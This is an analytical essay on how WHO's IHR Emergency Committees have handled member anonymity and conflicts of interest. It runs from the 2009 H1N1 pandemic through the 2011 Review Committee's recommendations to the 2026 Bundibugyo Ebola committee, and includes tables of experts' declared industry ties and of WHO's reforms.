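The second demand went further than WHO's promise to publish a summary of the relevant interests once the pandemic was over. The fourth is less strict than it sounds, because the Assembly defined neither a conflict nor a sensitive process. WHO could keep a member who had a consultancy and still claim to comply, either by classifying the consultancy as an interest that fell short of a conflict or by saying that an advisory committee does not make decisions. The wording also allows Mintzes's approach, because an expert who is excluded from decisions could still give evidence.

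In paragraph 8.5, the Assembly asked member states to consider a public fund for independent research, drug trials and expert advice, possibly paid for by a compulsory contribution from the pharmaceutical industry. Unlike the other measures, which screen existing experts, this one could increase the number of experts who have no ties to a particular company. For example, a university laboratory might test a vaccine with money from the fund instead of the manufacturer, and its head could then advise WHO without a tie to that company. Because the contribution would be compulsory, a company could not punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing its money. The fund would take years to help, since researchers would first have to build careers on it. The Assembly did not say how large the fund should be or who would choose the recipients, and it had no power to make governments create one.

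### The published interests

WHO published the names on 11 August 2010, the day after the emergency ended. Of the 15 members, one had left after the fifth meeting to join WHO's staff, and another had joined at the sixth. Ten members declared no relevant interests. The table, based on WHO's current version of the list, gives the other five and the committee's adviser, the epidemic modeller Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London. IFPMA is the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, the drug industry's trade body.

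| Expert | Payer | What the tie was | Sum stated | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nancy Cox, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | IFPMA | Support for her unit's vaccine research and virus isolation as a WHO collaborating centre | None | Institutional |
| Arnold Monto, University of Michigan | GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter, Sanofi | Current and past consultancies on influenza | Under 10,000 US dollars for each consultancy | Personal |
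| Arnold Monto (second entry) | Sanofi Pasteur | Grant to his research unit for a vaccine trial in 2007–2008 | None | Institutional |
| Claude Thibeault, aviation medicine consultant | International Air Transport Association | Consultant medical adviser since 2004 | None | Personal |
| John Wood, UK National Institute for Biological Standards and Control | Sanofi Pasteur, CSL, IFPMA, Novartis, Powdermed | Contract research on vaccines by his unit | None | Institutional |
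| Maria Zambon, UK Health Protection Agency | Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter, GSK | Contract work in her laboratory | None | Institutional |
| Neil Ferguson, adviser | Roche, Novartis, GSK Biologicals | Consultancies that ended in 2007 | Under 7,000 US dollars in total in 2007 | Personal |

Five of the six had ties to the pharmaceutical industry, and the sixth, Thibeault, had a tie to the airlines' trade association. Only Monto and Ferguson had received company money personally, and Ferguson's consultancies had ended about two years before the outbreak.

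Monto's ties were the most relevant to the Phase 6 declaration. He had advised four companies that made H1N1 vaccines used in Europe (GSK, Novartis, Baxter and Sanofi), and the declaration could trigger governments' contracts to buy those vaccines. His fifth client, Roche, had less at stake in the committee's work because a separate panel wrote WHO's advice on antiviral treatment. Still, a higher alert level could increase demand for Roche's antiviral, oseltamivir.

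WHO's summary does not show how much Monto earned from these consultancies. If he had one with each company, he could have earned up to 50,000 dollars in total, over a period that WHO did not state. A fee of "under 10,000" could be above or below the 5,000-dollar threshold in WHO's current guidelines. The entry lists only consultancies and a grant, so it is unclear whether WHO knew about the speaker's fees from GSK that Cohen and Carter had found.

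Wood's and Zambon's ties were relevant to the same contracts, and to the committee's advice in April 2009 on making seasonal and pandemic vaccine. In their case, the companies paid public laboratories for work. Wood's institute has to test vaccines, so replacing him with a colleague would probably not have removed the tie. Cox's interest could have affected the vaccine advice too. IFPMA was funding work that her unit did as part of WHO's own influenza network, so WHO had partly built this tie into the system it relied on.

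Ferguson had previously consulted for companies that sold antivirals and vaccines. As a modeller, he could have influenced the committee's view of how quickly the virus was spreading, which was the basis for each change of phase. But he was an adviser, not a member, and the committee could check his estimates against case reports from the affected countries.

Thibeault's tie to the airlines was relevant to a different decision, the committee's advice in April 2009 that closing borders would not work. Airlines lose money when governments close borders or discourage travel, so the advice suited them. But someone with no connection to the airlines could reasonably have given the same advice, since the virus had already reached several countries. Vaccine companies stood to gain from a higher alert and airlines had little to gain from one, so the financial interests on the committee did not all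 favour the same outcome.

The committee was unanimous on Phase 6, so members with no declared interests also supported it. This makes it less likely that company ties decided the outcome, but it doesn't rule out influence. The members with pharmaceutical ties included several leading influenza specialists, and colleagues from aviation or hospital infection control might have deferred to them. The published list doesn't show whether they did. The Review Committee considered the question of commercial influence in 2011.

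WHO concluded that none of the declared interests was a conflict that required excluding the expert, partly or fully. It did not explain how it assessed each case, for example why Monto did not have to leave the discussion of Phase 6 despite his current consultancies for vaccine manufacturers. Given this finding, the Assembly's fourth demand would not have removed any of the 15 members.

Under Mintzes's stricter rule, Cox, Monto, Wood, Zambon and Ferguson would have briefed the committee instead of sitting on it. The committee would have lost as members the heads of influenza or respiratory virus units at the American and British public health agencies, which supports Nicholson's warning about lost knowledge. But Tashiro, who ran the department of viral diseases and vaccine control at Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases, declared no interests, so at least one senior specialist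 without company ties was available. A rule like Japan's may be part of the reason.

Flynn welcomed the list but wanted the names released at the start of future emergencies. In a press release from PACE (2010), he said the public had a right to know "from the outset" who was recommending such a drastic step and what links they had to the industry. Governments had already bought the vaccine by August 2010, so nobody could use the declarations of interest to question the advice before governments acted on it.

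The list soon needed a correction. *WHO releases names of experts and advisor to the Emergency Committee*, a copy made by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, preserves the first version, which listed only Roche and GSK as companies Ferguson had consulted for. WHO later added Novartis, a major vaccine manufacturer, and explained that he had sent more information after publication. It did not say what had prompted him. The total for 2007 stayed under 7,000 dollars, but the omission had lasted through the committee's nine meetings. WHO depended on what experts chose to report, which an interviewee in the People's Health Movement's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* called "an honour-based system".

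## 2011: the Review Committee's verdict on secrecy and conflicts of interest

The official review of WHO's response had WHO's internal documents and answers from members of the Emergency Committee, which the journalists and Paul Flynn did not have. Chan proposed the review in January 2010, and WHO sent the final report of Harvey Fineberg's Review Committee to the World Health Assembly in May 2011. The reviewers found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's advice or decisions, but they concluded that WHO had managed its advisers' conflicts of interest poorly and should have named the Emergency Committee's members from the start.

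### How the reviewers worked

The Review Committee first met in Geneva on 12 April 2010, while the pandemic was still officially under way. WHO released the names of all 29 reviewers that day, four months before it named the Emergency Committee's members. Chan asked the reviewers for "a frank and critical assessment", according to CIDRAP News' *Expert panel begins review of WHO's pandemic response* (2010). They had to assess both how the IHR were working and the response to H1N1, so the questions about secrecy and industry ties were only part of their job.

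The Review Committee heard witnesses in sessions open to governments, outside organisations and the media, then deliberated in private. The witnesses included health officials from more than 20 countries and managers from Roche, Novartis, GSK and Sanofi Pasteur. Several of WHO's sharpest critics also testified, including Flynn, the BMJ's editor Fiona Godlee, and Tom Jefferson, whose interview with *Der Spiegel* had helped start the controversy. After the second round of hearings, Fineberg said he was struck by the chasm between the officials, who thought the response had worked well, and the critics. CIDRAP News' *WHO pandemic review wraps up second meeting* (2010) also reports that he said the aim was to learn lessons, not to assign blame.

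WHO gave the reviewers what they called "unfettered access" to its internal documents. Intellectual Property Watch's *Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds* (2010) reports that Chan repeated in September that all of WHO's records of the pandemic would be available to them. WHO staff answered written questions and prepared briefing notes on subjects such as the pandemic phases and the vaccine. Before their last meeting, in March 2011, the reviewers published their draft conclusions so governments and other organisations could comment.

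Outsiders could follow the hearings but could not check all the evidence behind the conclusions. The reviewers signed non-disclosure agreements before reading confidential legal documents. In July 2010, when reporters asked Fineberg to post the written submissions online, he said only that the committee would consider it.

### How independent the reviewers were

Chan chose the people who would judge her organisation. Journalists counted 13 reviewers from the IHR roster. This was to be expected, because under the system WHO described, review committees are drawn from the roster and WHO's other committees. A place on the roster meant only that WHO or a government had once thought the person qualified. The problem in the spring of 2010 was that nobody outside WHO could tell which of the 13 had also advised Chan during the pandemic, because the Emergency Committee's names were still secret.

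At least two of the reviewers, Mackenzie and Evans, had served on the Emergency Committee. Both withdrew from the review before its July meeting, but both also gave evidence to it. Mackenzie told the reviewers about the Emergency Committee's secrecy in April, while he was still a reviewer himself. Two other reviewers, Ziad Memish and Babatunde Osotimehin, had resigned by March 2011.

The reviewers' ties to government health bodies received less attention. WHO's membership list for that month, *IHR Review Committee Members* (2011), shows that 17 of the 25 remaining reviewers worked for health ministries or public health agencies, and four more had done so earlier. Three reviewers worked, or had worked, for the same employers as Emergency Committee members. Martin Cetron worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as did the Emergency Committee's Nancy Cox. Nobuhiko Okabe worked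 at the same Japanese institute as Masato Tashiro, and Patricia Troop had been chief executive of the UK Health Protection Agency, which employed Maria Zambon.

None of these links involved money from a vaccine company. But the reviewers were judging people from their own profession, and many came from governments that had acted on WHO's advice. That could have made them sympathetic on close questions, such as how much caution was reasonable in June 2009. They still criticised WHO over secrecy, conflicts of interest and its dealings with the media. They published their own biographies and declarations of interests with the report, so readers could look for such links.

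Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who had led the response, reportedly said at the start that the review would not second-guess the decision to declare a pandemic. The reviewers did examine that decision, including its timing and the definition of a pandemic it relied on.

### The survey of the Emergency Committee

The reviewers e-mailed the Emergency Committee's members to ask about their experience, particularly of anonymity. Eight of the 15 members replied, as did the adviser, Neil Ferguson. Five respondents thought WHO should disclose the names, and four, including Mackenzie, thought it should not.

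Those who favoured disclosure said that openness might give people more confidence in the recommendations. They also thought that keeping the names secret had damaged WHO's reputation and would bring more pressure in future. Some added that WHO would have to help the experts it named deal with legal problems and the media.

The published results don't show which side Ferguson took, so the split among the members themselves could have been five to three for disclosure or four to four. Seven members did not reply. If all seven had favoured disclosure, the overall count would have been 12 to four in favour. If all seven had opposed it, the count would have been 11 to five against. The survey therefore cannot show what most of the committee wanted. It also left out anyone who might have refused to serve if WHO had planned to publish the names.

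But nine answers are enough to cast doubt on one possible defense of secrecy, that no serious expert would do this work under his or her own name. Five people who had done the work, and whom the secrecy was supposed to protect, thought the names should be public.

### Mackenzie's case for anonymity

Mackenzie gave the fullest defence of secrecy. He had worked with WHO during the SARS outbreak and had seen drug companies, firms that wanted to supply diagnostic tests, and governments put pressure on experts. "The pressure the EC [Emergency Committee] could be under would be enormous," he told the reviewers. He considered anonymity "absolutely essential" and suggested writing it into the committee's terms of reference. His argument holds only if outside pressure is a real problem, secrecy prevents it, and no safeguard with fewer drawbacks would be good enough.

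Such pressure is plausible. Several governments had openly lobbied against Phase 6 in May 2009, and the reviewers called WHO's wish to shield its experts understandable. There is less evidence of pressure from companies. None of the nine respondents had noticed pressure from third parties, which could mean that secrecy worked or that there was little pressure to block. Mackenzie said nobody from the industry had approached him, although he was the only publicly named member and so the one companies were most likely to contact.

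It is less clear that secrecy prevents the pressure. The governments that wanted WHO to delay Phase 6 did not need the members' names, because they could make their case at the World Health Assembly. Their pressure on WHO evidently reached the committee, since Mackenzie mentioned their plea when he explained the committee's caution, and added that "we really wanted to be absolutely certain before we jumped to that level". Secrecy would also have done little to stop a company that already employed a member as a consultant, because the company could ask the member directly. Secrecy was most effective at shutting out people without contacts on the committee, such as journalists and independent researchers.

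Secrecy also works less well the longer it lasts. A company can hardly organise a lobbying campaign during one of WHO's one-day consultations, but over 15 months it has time to find out who the members are. Meanwhile, the public waits longer to learn whose advice governments are following.

The weakest part of the case for secrecy is the claim that nothing else would protect the members. As the journalists had pointed out, WHO already named the members of its vaccine group publicly. That group's advice also affected sales more directly than the Emergency Committee's did, because it covered which groups to vaccinate and how many doses to give. For example, planners had expected people to need two doses, and some countries had vaccine left over when one proved enough in most situations.

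Confidential discussions, which the reviewers wanted to keep, can also protect members. If a company cannot find out what a member said, it cannot easily reward or punish that member for it. A secret ballot gives voters the same protection, which is why the register of voters can be open to inspection.

Salisbury, who also testified to the Review Committee, would have reserved secrecy for cases where publicity endangers the advisers. Naming experts helps guard against company pressure, because they can report it and outsiders can watch for signs of influence. But it puts experts at risk when violent people might target them. Mackenzie described lobbying, which by Salisbury's test did not justify 15 months of anonymity.

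The reviewers reached a similar conclusion "on balance". They sympathised with WHO's difficulty in changing its policy midway, partly because a change would have looked like giving in to its critics. A better reason to hesitate was that the members had joined on the understanding that WHO would not name them until the end. But WHO could have asked them to agree to being named earlier, and the survey suggests that several would have agreed.

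### Whether Phase 6 served the manufacturers

The reviewers concluded that WHO had waited to declare Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in communities in several regions, rather than rushing the declaration to benefit manufacturers. This is the best evidence on whether WHO acted for the manufacturers, because a company whose contract depended on Phase 6 stood to gain from an early declaration.

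WHO also had opportunities to declare Phase 6 sooner. By 28 April, laboratories had confirmed cases in Europe, Israel and New Zealand. Many early cases were in returning travellers and did not meet the test for Phase 6, but an official who wanted to help the manufacturers could have argued in May that local spread in Europe already met it.

Work on the vaccine also began before WHO declared Phase 6. The virus's gene sequence was public on 27 April, manufacturers had samples by 8 May, and the first candidate vaccine strain was ready on 27 May. The date of the declaration therefore mattered mainly for contracts triggered by it, and WHO's delay was unhelpful to the companies with those contracts.

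Manufacturers could still have benefited from WHO declaring a pandemic at all. Whether there was a pandemic to declare depends on the definition, and the reviewers' comparison of WHO's plans gives critics some support. Under the 1999 plan, WHO would declare a pandemic when a new virus had spread between countries and serious illness and death were likely "in at least one segment of the population". The 2005 plan included severity among the factors that could distinguish Phases 3, 4 and 5. Only the 2009 plan clearly separated severity from spread. The reviewers held that none of the plans explicitly made severity a defining requirement, so WHO could reasonably say that it had not changed the definition. That is a generous reading of the 1999 plan, which appears to make severity a condition for declaring a pandemic. The reviewers attributed the 2009 wording to long-standing efforts to make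 the guidance clearer.

However, H1N1 might well have met the older condition too. A study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June 2009 found that 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Figures from hospital patients exaggerate the risk to everyone infected, but the 1999 wording required serious illness in only one part of the population, and the virus disproportionately affected young people. WHO could probably have declared a pandemic even if it had kept severity in the test.

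The reviewers also rejected the criticism that WHO had vastly overstated the danger. They argued that the only fair way to judge WHO was by what people knew at the time, and that severity remained very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine. A council of scientific advisers to the US president also feared worse. In August 2009, it described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the middle and top of that range proved about five times too high.

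### What the finding of "no evidence" supports

The Review Committee said that, as far as it could determine, no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. It also said that its own inquiry had found no evidence of "attempted or actual influence". The inquiry relied on internal and external documents and on interviews with WHO staff, members of the Emergency Committee and the vaccine group, and industry representatives.

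The interviews are weaker evidence than WHO's internal papers. Most of these witnesses would have damaged themselves by admitting to improper influence, while staff wrote many of the papers before they knew that anyone would investigate. But the reviewers describe having full access only to WHO's documents, not to those of the companies or the experts, so they could have missed a payment or private conversation that never reached WHO's files. For example, the evidence of Monto's speaker's fees in 2009 came from GSK's published figures.

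A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find any problem that existed. To use invented numbers, someone might start with a 20% suspicion that a manufacturer directly lobbied WHO over Phase 6, and think the reviewers had an 80% chance of finding signs of it if it had happened. When the reviewers find nothing, that suspicion should fall to about 5%. The same person might also have a 20% suspicion that years of consultancy work had made some members readier to see a need for vaccines. Such an effect leaves few traces, so the reviewers might have had only a 10% chance of detecting it, and the suspicion should fall only to about 18%. The same finding is therefore much stronger evidence against direct lobbying than against subtler bias.

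The reviewers thought critics had ignored another explanation for WHO's behaviour, that public health officials feel a strong duty to prevent disease and save lives. This is plausible and would account for much of what WHO did. But it doesn't rule out commercial influence, because both would lead an expert to recommend preparing a vaccine.

The Review Committee also found no evidence of malfeasance, but it still criticised how WHO handled conflicts of interest. The two findings are compatible because an expert can be biased without doing anything wrong, and WHO can handle conflicts badly even if they never affect its advice. The Review Committee found that WHO's procedures for disclosing, recognising and managing conflicts were not robust, systematic or open enough, and that WHO had not dealt with the Emergency Committee's potential conflicts in good time. It also accepted as legitimate the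 complaint that WHO had been slow to disclose the ties of experts who advised on its pandemic plans, which had been the journalists' main point about the 2004 guidance.

In its findings on conflicts, the Review Committee recorded WHO's decision not to exclude any of the members with declared interests, but did not judge whether that decision was right. It left open whether someone with Monto's consultancies should have taken part in the discussion of Phase 6.

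Secrecy had also harmed WHO. The Review Committee wrote in its report that WHO's reluctance to admit mistakes, including mistakes over members' names and conflicts of interest, had made it less able to rebut false accusations, such as collusion with drug companies. WHO could have answered part of that charge in 2009 by publishing the members' names and interests, since most members had no relevant interests.

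### Where the Parliamentary Assembly disagreed

The Parliamentary Assembly and the Review Committee agreed that WHO had been wrong to keep the names secret. They seem to disagree about wasted money partly because they examined different questions. The Assembly condemned the waste, whereas the Review Committee stated that it was not assessing the cost-effectiveness of the response or the performance of individual countries. Its report therefore doesn't address Flynn's complaint about France's unused vaccine.

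The Assembly and the Review Committee disagreed about severity. The Assembly, which voted after it was clear that most patients had recovered easily, thought the response had frightened people without justification. The Review Committee thought the early reports from Mexico had justified serious concern. Relying on those reports is the fairer way to judge a decision made in June 2009, but they are a weaker defence of what WHO and governments did later, when they had better information.

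The reviewers thought critics were wrong to infer "invisible commercial influences" from WHO's actions. Flynn's suspicion was understandable in June 2010, when WHO was withholding the information that could have confirmed or dispelled it. By 2011 the reviewers had the names, the declarations and WHO's files, and had heard Flynn's testimony, so their finding deserves more weight on what happened inside WHO. WHO had not chosen the Assembly's members, however, and that advantage matters more for questions of judgement, such as which ties should disqualify an expert.

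### Recommendation 6

The Review Committee made its proposals for the Emergency Committee in the sixth of its 15 recommendations. It asked WHO to lead the work on these proposals and complete it within a year. It proposed that the Emergency Committee include a wider range of expertise and that every member be invited to take part in all major deliberations. The other proposals deal with appointments and conflicts of interest.

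The Review Committee recommended that WHO disclose members' identities and relevant background, experience and relationships when it proposes to appoint them. All members would then serve a probationary period during which the public could comment. This arrangement suits an emergency because WHO can convene the committee at once and hear objections while the members work. In 2009, a one-month comment period starting with the first meeting on 25 April would have ended before the committee discussed Phase 6 in June. It would have been too late for the declaration of the PHEIC and for Phases 4 and 5, which all fell within the first five days. The recommendation does not specify how long probation should last, who would assess the comments, or what would happen to advice from a member whom WHO then removed.

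Public comment might have caught one of the known gaps in the 2010 disclosures, Ferguson's past work for Novartis, if a reader had known of it. It would have been less useful for catching the speaker's fees that GSK paid Monto after the committee had begun its work. To catch those, WHO would need updated declarations throughout the emergency. Public comment could also expose experts to the pressure that Mackenzie feared, since a company or government could use it to attack an expert whose views it disliked. The recommendation does not include the legal and media support that some members had asked for.

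The Review Committee also said WHO should set clear standards for when a conflict of interest disqualifies someone, and clear procedures for making exceptions to obtain "necessary expertise or balance". This is more flexible than the Assembly's demand to exclude everyone with a conflict from sensitive decisions. For example, WHO could appoint a virologist with company funding if it could show why it needed her. Such exceptions could become routine in a field where many leading specialists work with manufacturers, but WHO would at least have to explain its choice, which it had not done for Monto.

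The reviewers accepted that the committee's discussions should stay confidential so that the Director-General receives candid advice, but they argued that this "heightens the burden of transparency on standards for appointment". Outsiders who can't follow the discussions can judge the advice only by who gave it and how WHO selected them. In 2009 WHO withheld that information too, so the public had to take the committee's independence on trust.

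Finally, the reviewers wanted WHO to appoint an ethics officer as part of a more active approach to conflicts of interest. The officer could take over some of the work of judging conflicts from staff who urgently need an expert for a meeting the next day. The recommendation does not give the officer power to overrule those staff or the Director-General.

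## 2011 to 2026: what WHO changed and what remains confidential

WHO now names its advisers during an emergency instead of waiting until it is over. By 2019 at the latest, it was publishing the names of members of committees that were still meeting, and a treaty amendment now obliges the Director-General to tell governments who the members are. WHO's handling of conflicts of interest has changed less. It has published summaries of declared interests for some committees, but not its reasons for clearing an expert. Readers also often learn little about how a committee reached its advice.

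### Naming the members

By early May 2026, WHO had listed 11 Emergency Committees on its website, from H1N1 to the mpox committee of 2024. For the Ebola epidemic that began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2018, it published biographies as well as names. WHO's *Biographies of Members of, and Advisers to the Meeting* describes the career of the chair, Robert Steffen, including his professorship in Zurich, his leadership of a WHO collaborating centre for travellers' health and a second post at the University of Texas. A journalist can use a biography like this to work out where to look for ties, but it isn't a declaration of interests, and a list of university posts doesn't show whether a company also paid the expert for advice.

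Members can now be open about their role. Members of the H1N1 committee could not confirm to journalists that they belonged to it. In July 2022, UCLA announced two members of the first mpox committee, which had first met only on 23 June. Its announcement, *Fielding School professors named to WHO monkeypox panel*, identified them as Anne Rimoin, who had studied the disease in Central Africa for two decades, and Zunyou Wu, chief epidemiologist of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Rimoin also commented publicly on the outbreak.

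The published lists include more examples of WHO choosing the same people again. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee* names Steffen as vice-chair and the Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori as rapporteur. Steffen went on to chair the later Ebola committee, and Tomori joined the 2024 mpox committee. The Director-General has already seen how returning members advise, so an expert who wants to be invited again has some reason to be agreeable, which a form about company payments would not reveal.

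### What the lists show about interests

The 2024 mpox committee is the most recent to have finished its work. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* lists its 16 members and one adviser with their posts, but does not summarize their interests. WHO may have published a summary elsewhere. Without one, readers have to start from the members' employers to look for conflicts of interest.

Two members worked at research institutes that also manufacture vaccines, Ousmane Faye at the Institut Pasteur de Dakar in Senegal and Eduardo Hage Carmo at Fiocruz in Brazil. The adviser, Nicaise Ndembi, worked for the International Vaccine Institute. Vaccines mattered in the mpox outbreak because WHO's immunisation experts recommended two of them and supplies were short. These jobs make it reasonable to ask about conflicts of interest, but they don't show that one existed, since an institute can make vaccines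 against other diseases and have nothing to gain from mpox. WHO could have settled the question for each person with a one-line statement.

WHO has published such statements for other committees. A July 2024 copy of WHO's *Poliovirus IHR Emergency Committee* lists interests for at least three experts, all of them seats on regional commissions that certify polio eradication. Although these are positions rather than payments, they are relevant because someone whose commission has certified a region polio-free might be reluctant to conclude that the virus is spreading there again. The polio committee was still sitting, so readers could weigh these interests while its advice was in force, which they could not do in 2009.

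After listing the polio experts' interests, WHO uses almost the same sentence to clear them to take part as on its H1N1 page. Almost the same words therefore cleared Arnold Monto's paid consultancies for vaccine manufacturers and the polio experts' seats on certification commissions. The two cases need different reasoning, but WHO did not publish its reasoning for either.

### How WHO would handle a declaration today

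A hypothetical case set in the 2026 Ebola epidemic shows how WHO's guidelines on declarations of interests would work in practice. Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus, caused the epidemic, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for it. In WHO's *Temporary recommendations* (2026), issued that May, the Director-General called for urgent studies comparing diagnostic tests to find out whether Radione, a commercial system already used in the field, worked properly.

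Suppose WHO had invited a virologist who earned 8,000 dollars that year for advising the maker of a rival test. Her fee would count as significant under the guidelines. The staff running the meeting would then consider whether anyone else with her knowledge was free that week. For a common virus they could probably find a replacement, but few people have worked on this one.

Recusal would work better here than in a discussion of whether an outbreak is a PHEIC. The recommendations cover many subjects, such as burials, contact tracing and the screening of departing travellers, and a committee can discuss them separately, so she would have to miss only the discussion of tests. This suggests that recusal becomes more practical after the declaration, when the committee spends more of its time on detailed measures.

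If WHO admitted her, outsiders might see a short summary of the consultancy, but not the staff's assessment of it. If WHO excluded her before the first meeting, outsiders would probably never learn that it had considered her. The published lists therefore show only the interests that WHO accepted, so outsiders cannot tell from them how strict WHO is.

### How much of Recommendation 6 WHO adopted

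The table compares WHO's practice up to 2026 with what the Review Committee proposed in 2011. A proposal is marked "adopted" if WHO now does what the committee asked, whether or not the committee's report was the reason.

| Proposal | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Include a wider range of expertise | Partly adopted | The 2024 mpox committee included a specialist in access to medicines and a former head of food safety. No member's job title mentions veterinary science, risk communication or systematic reviews. |
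| Invite every member to all major deliberations | Partly adopted | Of the 16 members of the 2024 mpox committee, 15 attended the first meeting. The treaty still does not require WHO to invite them all. |
| Disclose members' identities, background and relationships when proposing to appoint them | Partly adopted | WHO names members while they serve. It summarised the polio committee's interests but gave none beside the names of the 2024 mpox committee. |
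| Give the public a chance to comment during a probationary period | Not adopted | WHO's committee pages mention neither probation nor a comment period. |
| Set clear standards for disqualification and procedures for exceptions | Partly adopted | The guidelines set a threshold for significant fees and describe when disclosure is not enough. They do not say which ties disqualify an expert. |
| Appoint an ethics officer | Adopted | WHO's staff can refer difficult declarations to an ethics office, though they still make the first assessment. |

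Public comment is the clearest failure. The reviewers' proposal would not have delayed the first meeting, which weakens any argument by WHO that emergencies move too fast for public comment. The 2024 mpox committee did advise a declaration on the day it first met, but it existed for more than a year and met five times, so WHO could have considered objections between meetings.

WHO also publishes details of its experts in slower work. WHO's *Guideline Development Group for Infection Prevention and Control* lists the experts on a panel about Ebola. WHO explains there that it publishes names and short biographies to manage conflicts of interest better and to strengthen public trust. Readers who know of a tie missing from a biography can then tell WHO. WHO could do the same for the IHR roster before an emergency begins, and would then need to check only for recent changes when it formed a committee.

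WHO has no fixed standard for disqualifying experts and weighs their ties case by case. An expert with large consultancy fees can therefore join a committee without WHO having to call this an exception or explain why no other expert was suitable.

### The 2024 treaty amendments

Member states amended the IHR in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025, as WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* confirms. Under the 2005 text of Article 49, the Director-General had to send governments the committee's views. Under the amended article, the Director-General must also send them the committee's composition along with the decision to declare an emergency, so withholding the names for 15 months, as in 2009, would now break the treaty.

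This duty is only to governments, and it does not cover members' interests. A future Director-General could in theory send the names to health ministries without posting them on the website. But a list sent to almost 200 governments would be hard to keep secret, since any of them could publish it.

The amended Article 48 changes little about who can serve, and the members should still include someone nominated by an affected state. Several members of the 2024 mpox committee came from African countries with outbreaks, but WHO's page on the committee doesn't identify which of them a government had nominated.

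The new text also expressly places the Emergency Committee under WHO's general regulations for expert panels, which require members to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Previously, the treaty's articles on the committee contained no link to such a duty. The new text does not make independence from industry a criterion for selection.

A state that rejects an amendment in time is not bound by it, and the United States rejected this set in July 2025. The rejection has little effect on disclosure of the names, because the Director-General is responsible for disclosing them and WHO already publishes them.

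The amendments also created the pandemic emergency, a level of alarm above the PHEIC. Committees now advise on both. If governments make vaccine orders conditional on the new level, as some did with Phase 6, members' ties to manufacturers could matter as much as they did in 2009.

### Criticism of the committees' reasoning

After WHO began naming members, critics turned to the advice itself. Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott argued in *Transparency in IHR emergency committee decision making* (2019) that the committees' reasoning was too opaque. The main emergency under discussion that year was the Ebola epidemic in the eastern DRC, which the Director-General declared a PHEIC after the committee's fourth meeting, on 17 July, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*.

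The committee had therefore met three times without a declaration. There could be good reasons for the change, such as the virus reaching a new city. But members might also have reconsidered the same facts, or given weight to something outside the treaty's definition, such as the harm a declaration could do to trade. Readers can tell which explanation is right only if the committee explains how it applied each part of the definition and what had changed since the previous meeting.

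Publishing the committee's reasoning also helps with conflicts of interest. If a committee explains that it advised declaring an emergency because cases had appeared in three more countries, anyone can check the case reports. If it gives only a conclusion, readers have to rely on the members' judgement, and the members' financial ties matter more. WHO cannot always find leading specialists without ties, so it needs safeguards that work even when some members have them. A full explanation is one of the few that do, but it is only a partial safeguard because a biased expert can also choose which facts to include.

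WHO has been more open about disagreement than about reasoning. It disclosed that the 2022 mpox committee failed to reach consensus. In August 2024, the chair of the next mpox committee, Dimie Ogoina, described its first meeting to reporters. TRT World's *WHO declares mpox a global health emergency* reports him saying that the 15 members present unanimously considered the outbreak an extraordinary event, and that many feared the known cases were "the tip of the iceberg". This was useful, but an extraordinary event is only one element of the definition of a PHEIC, and his remark, as reported, did not show whether members were unanimous on the others.

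### The Ebola committee of 2026

On 17 May 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC over the Bundibugyo epidemic in the DRC and Uganda, two days before the most recent committee first met. At a press briefing (WHO, 2026), he said that no Director-General had previously declared a PHEIC before convening a committee. He said he had consulted both countries' health ministers and that the situation required urgent action.

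Article 12 can be read as allowing the Director-General to declare a PHEIC before the committee meets if the affected states agree. This new order reduces one conflict-of-interest risk, since no member could have used a seat on the committee to bring about the declaration. It also makes the committee a weaker check on the Director-General. To advise against the PHEIC on 19 May, members would have had to publicly contradict the person who had just appointed them, over a decision that governments were already acting on.

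WHO published *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* on 22 May 2026. It contains several pages of recommendations but only two sentences about the committee's views. In the first, WHO reports that the committee's advice "aligned with" the Director-General's decision that the epidemic was a PHEIC and not a pandemic emergency. The second describes the setting as one of the most challenging possible and adds that any response has to take account of local conditions. WHO did not say how the members applied the treaty's criteria or whether they considered any argument against the declaration.

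"Aligned" could describe a unanimous committee or a majority with several doubters, and WHO gave no count. It mentioned no dissent, but this is only weak evidence that everyone agreed, because a summary this short might have left out a minority view.

The statement also makes it hard to separate the committee's judgement from that of WHO's staff. It attributes the risk assessments to the staff, who rated the risk very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the region, and low for the rest of the world. But Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* attributed the high national and regional ratings and the low global rating to the committee. The members may well have agreed with the staff, but if they simply accepted WHO's assessment, their agreement adds less than an independent judgement would.

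The statement doesn't include the members' names or interests, so readers have to look for them elsewhere. WHO also issued the recommendations as a separate document, which links to a web page for the committee. WHO has listed the members of earlier committees on such pages. Members' interests could have mattered for several of the recommendations. Besides the comparison of diagnostic tests, the Director-General asked for clinical trials of candidate drugs and vaccines, and advised against suspending flights. A member with ties to an airline or to a developer of one of those vaccines could have had a conflict of interest.

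WHO published more after the second meeting, which lasted five hours on 18 August. The Director-General issued new recommendations on 24 August, and the committee's report followed four days later. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), the report opens with a statement by the committee itself, whereas in 2009 the public received only Chan's statements. WHO's summary of the report says the committee praised Uganda, which had detected no new cases since 16 July, but was gravely concerned about the epidemic's rapid growth and spread in the DRC.

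Readers can also see how the advice changed. WHO marked the August recommendations as new, modified or extended compared with those of May. For instance, it labelled a recommendation for a single national plan as new, and explained that this came from splitting an earlier, longer one. The labels help governments update their own measures, and would help anyone checking whether the advice had moved in a company's favour. They do not show whether a change began with the members or with WHO's staff.

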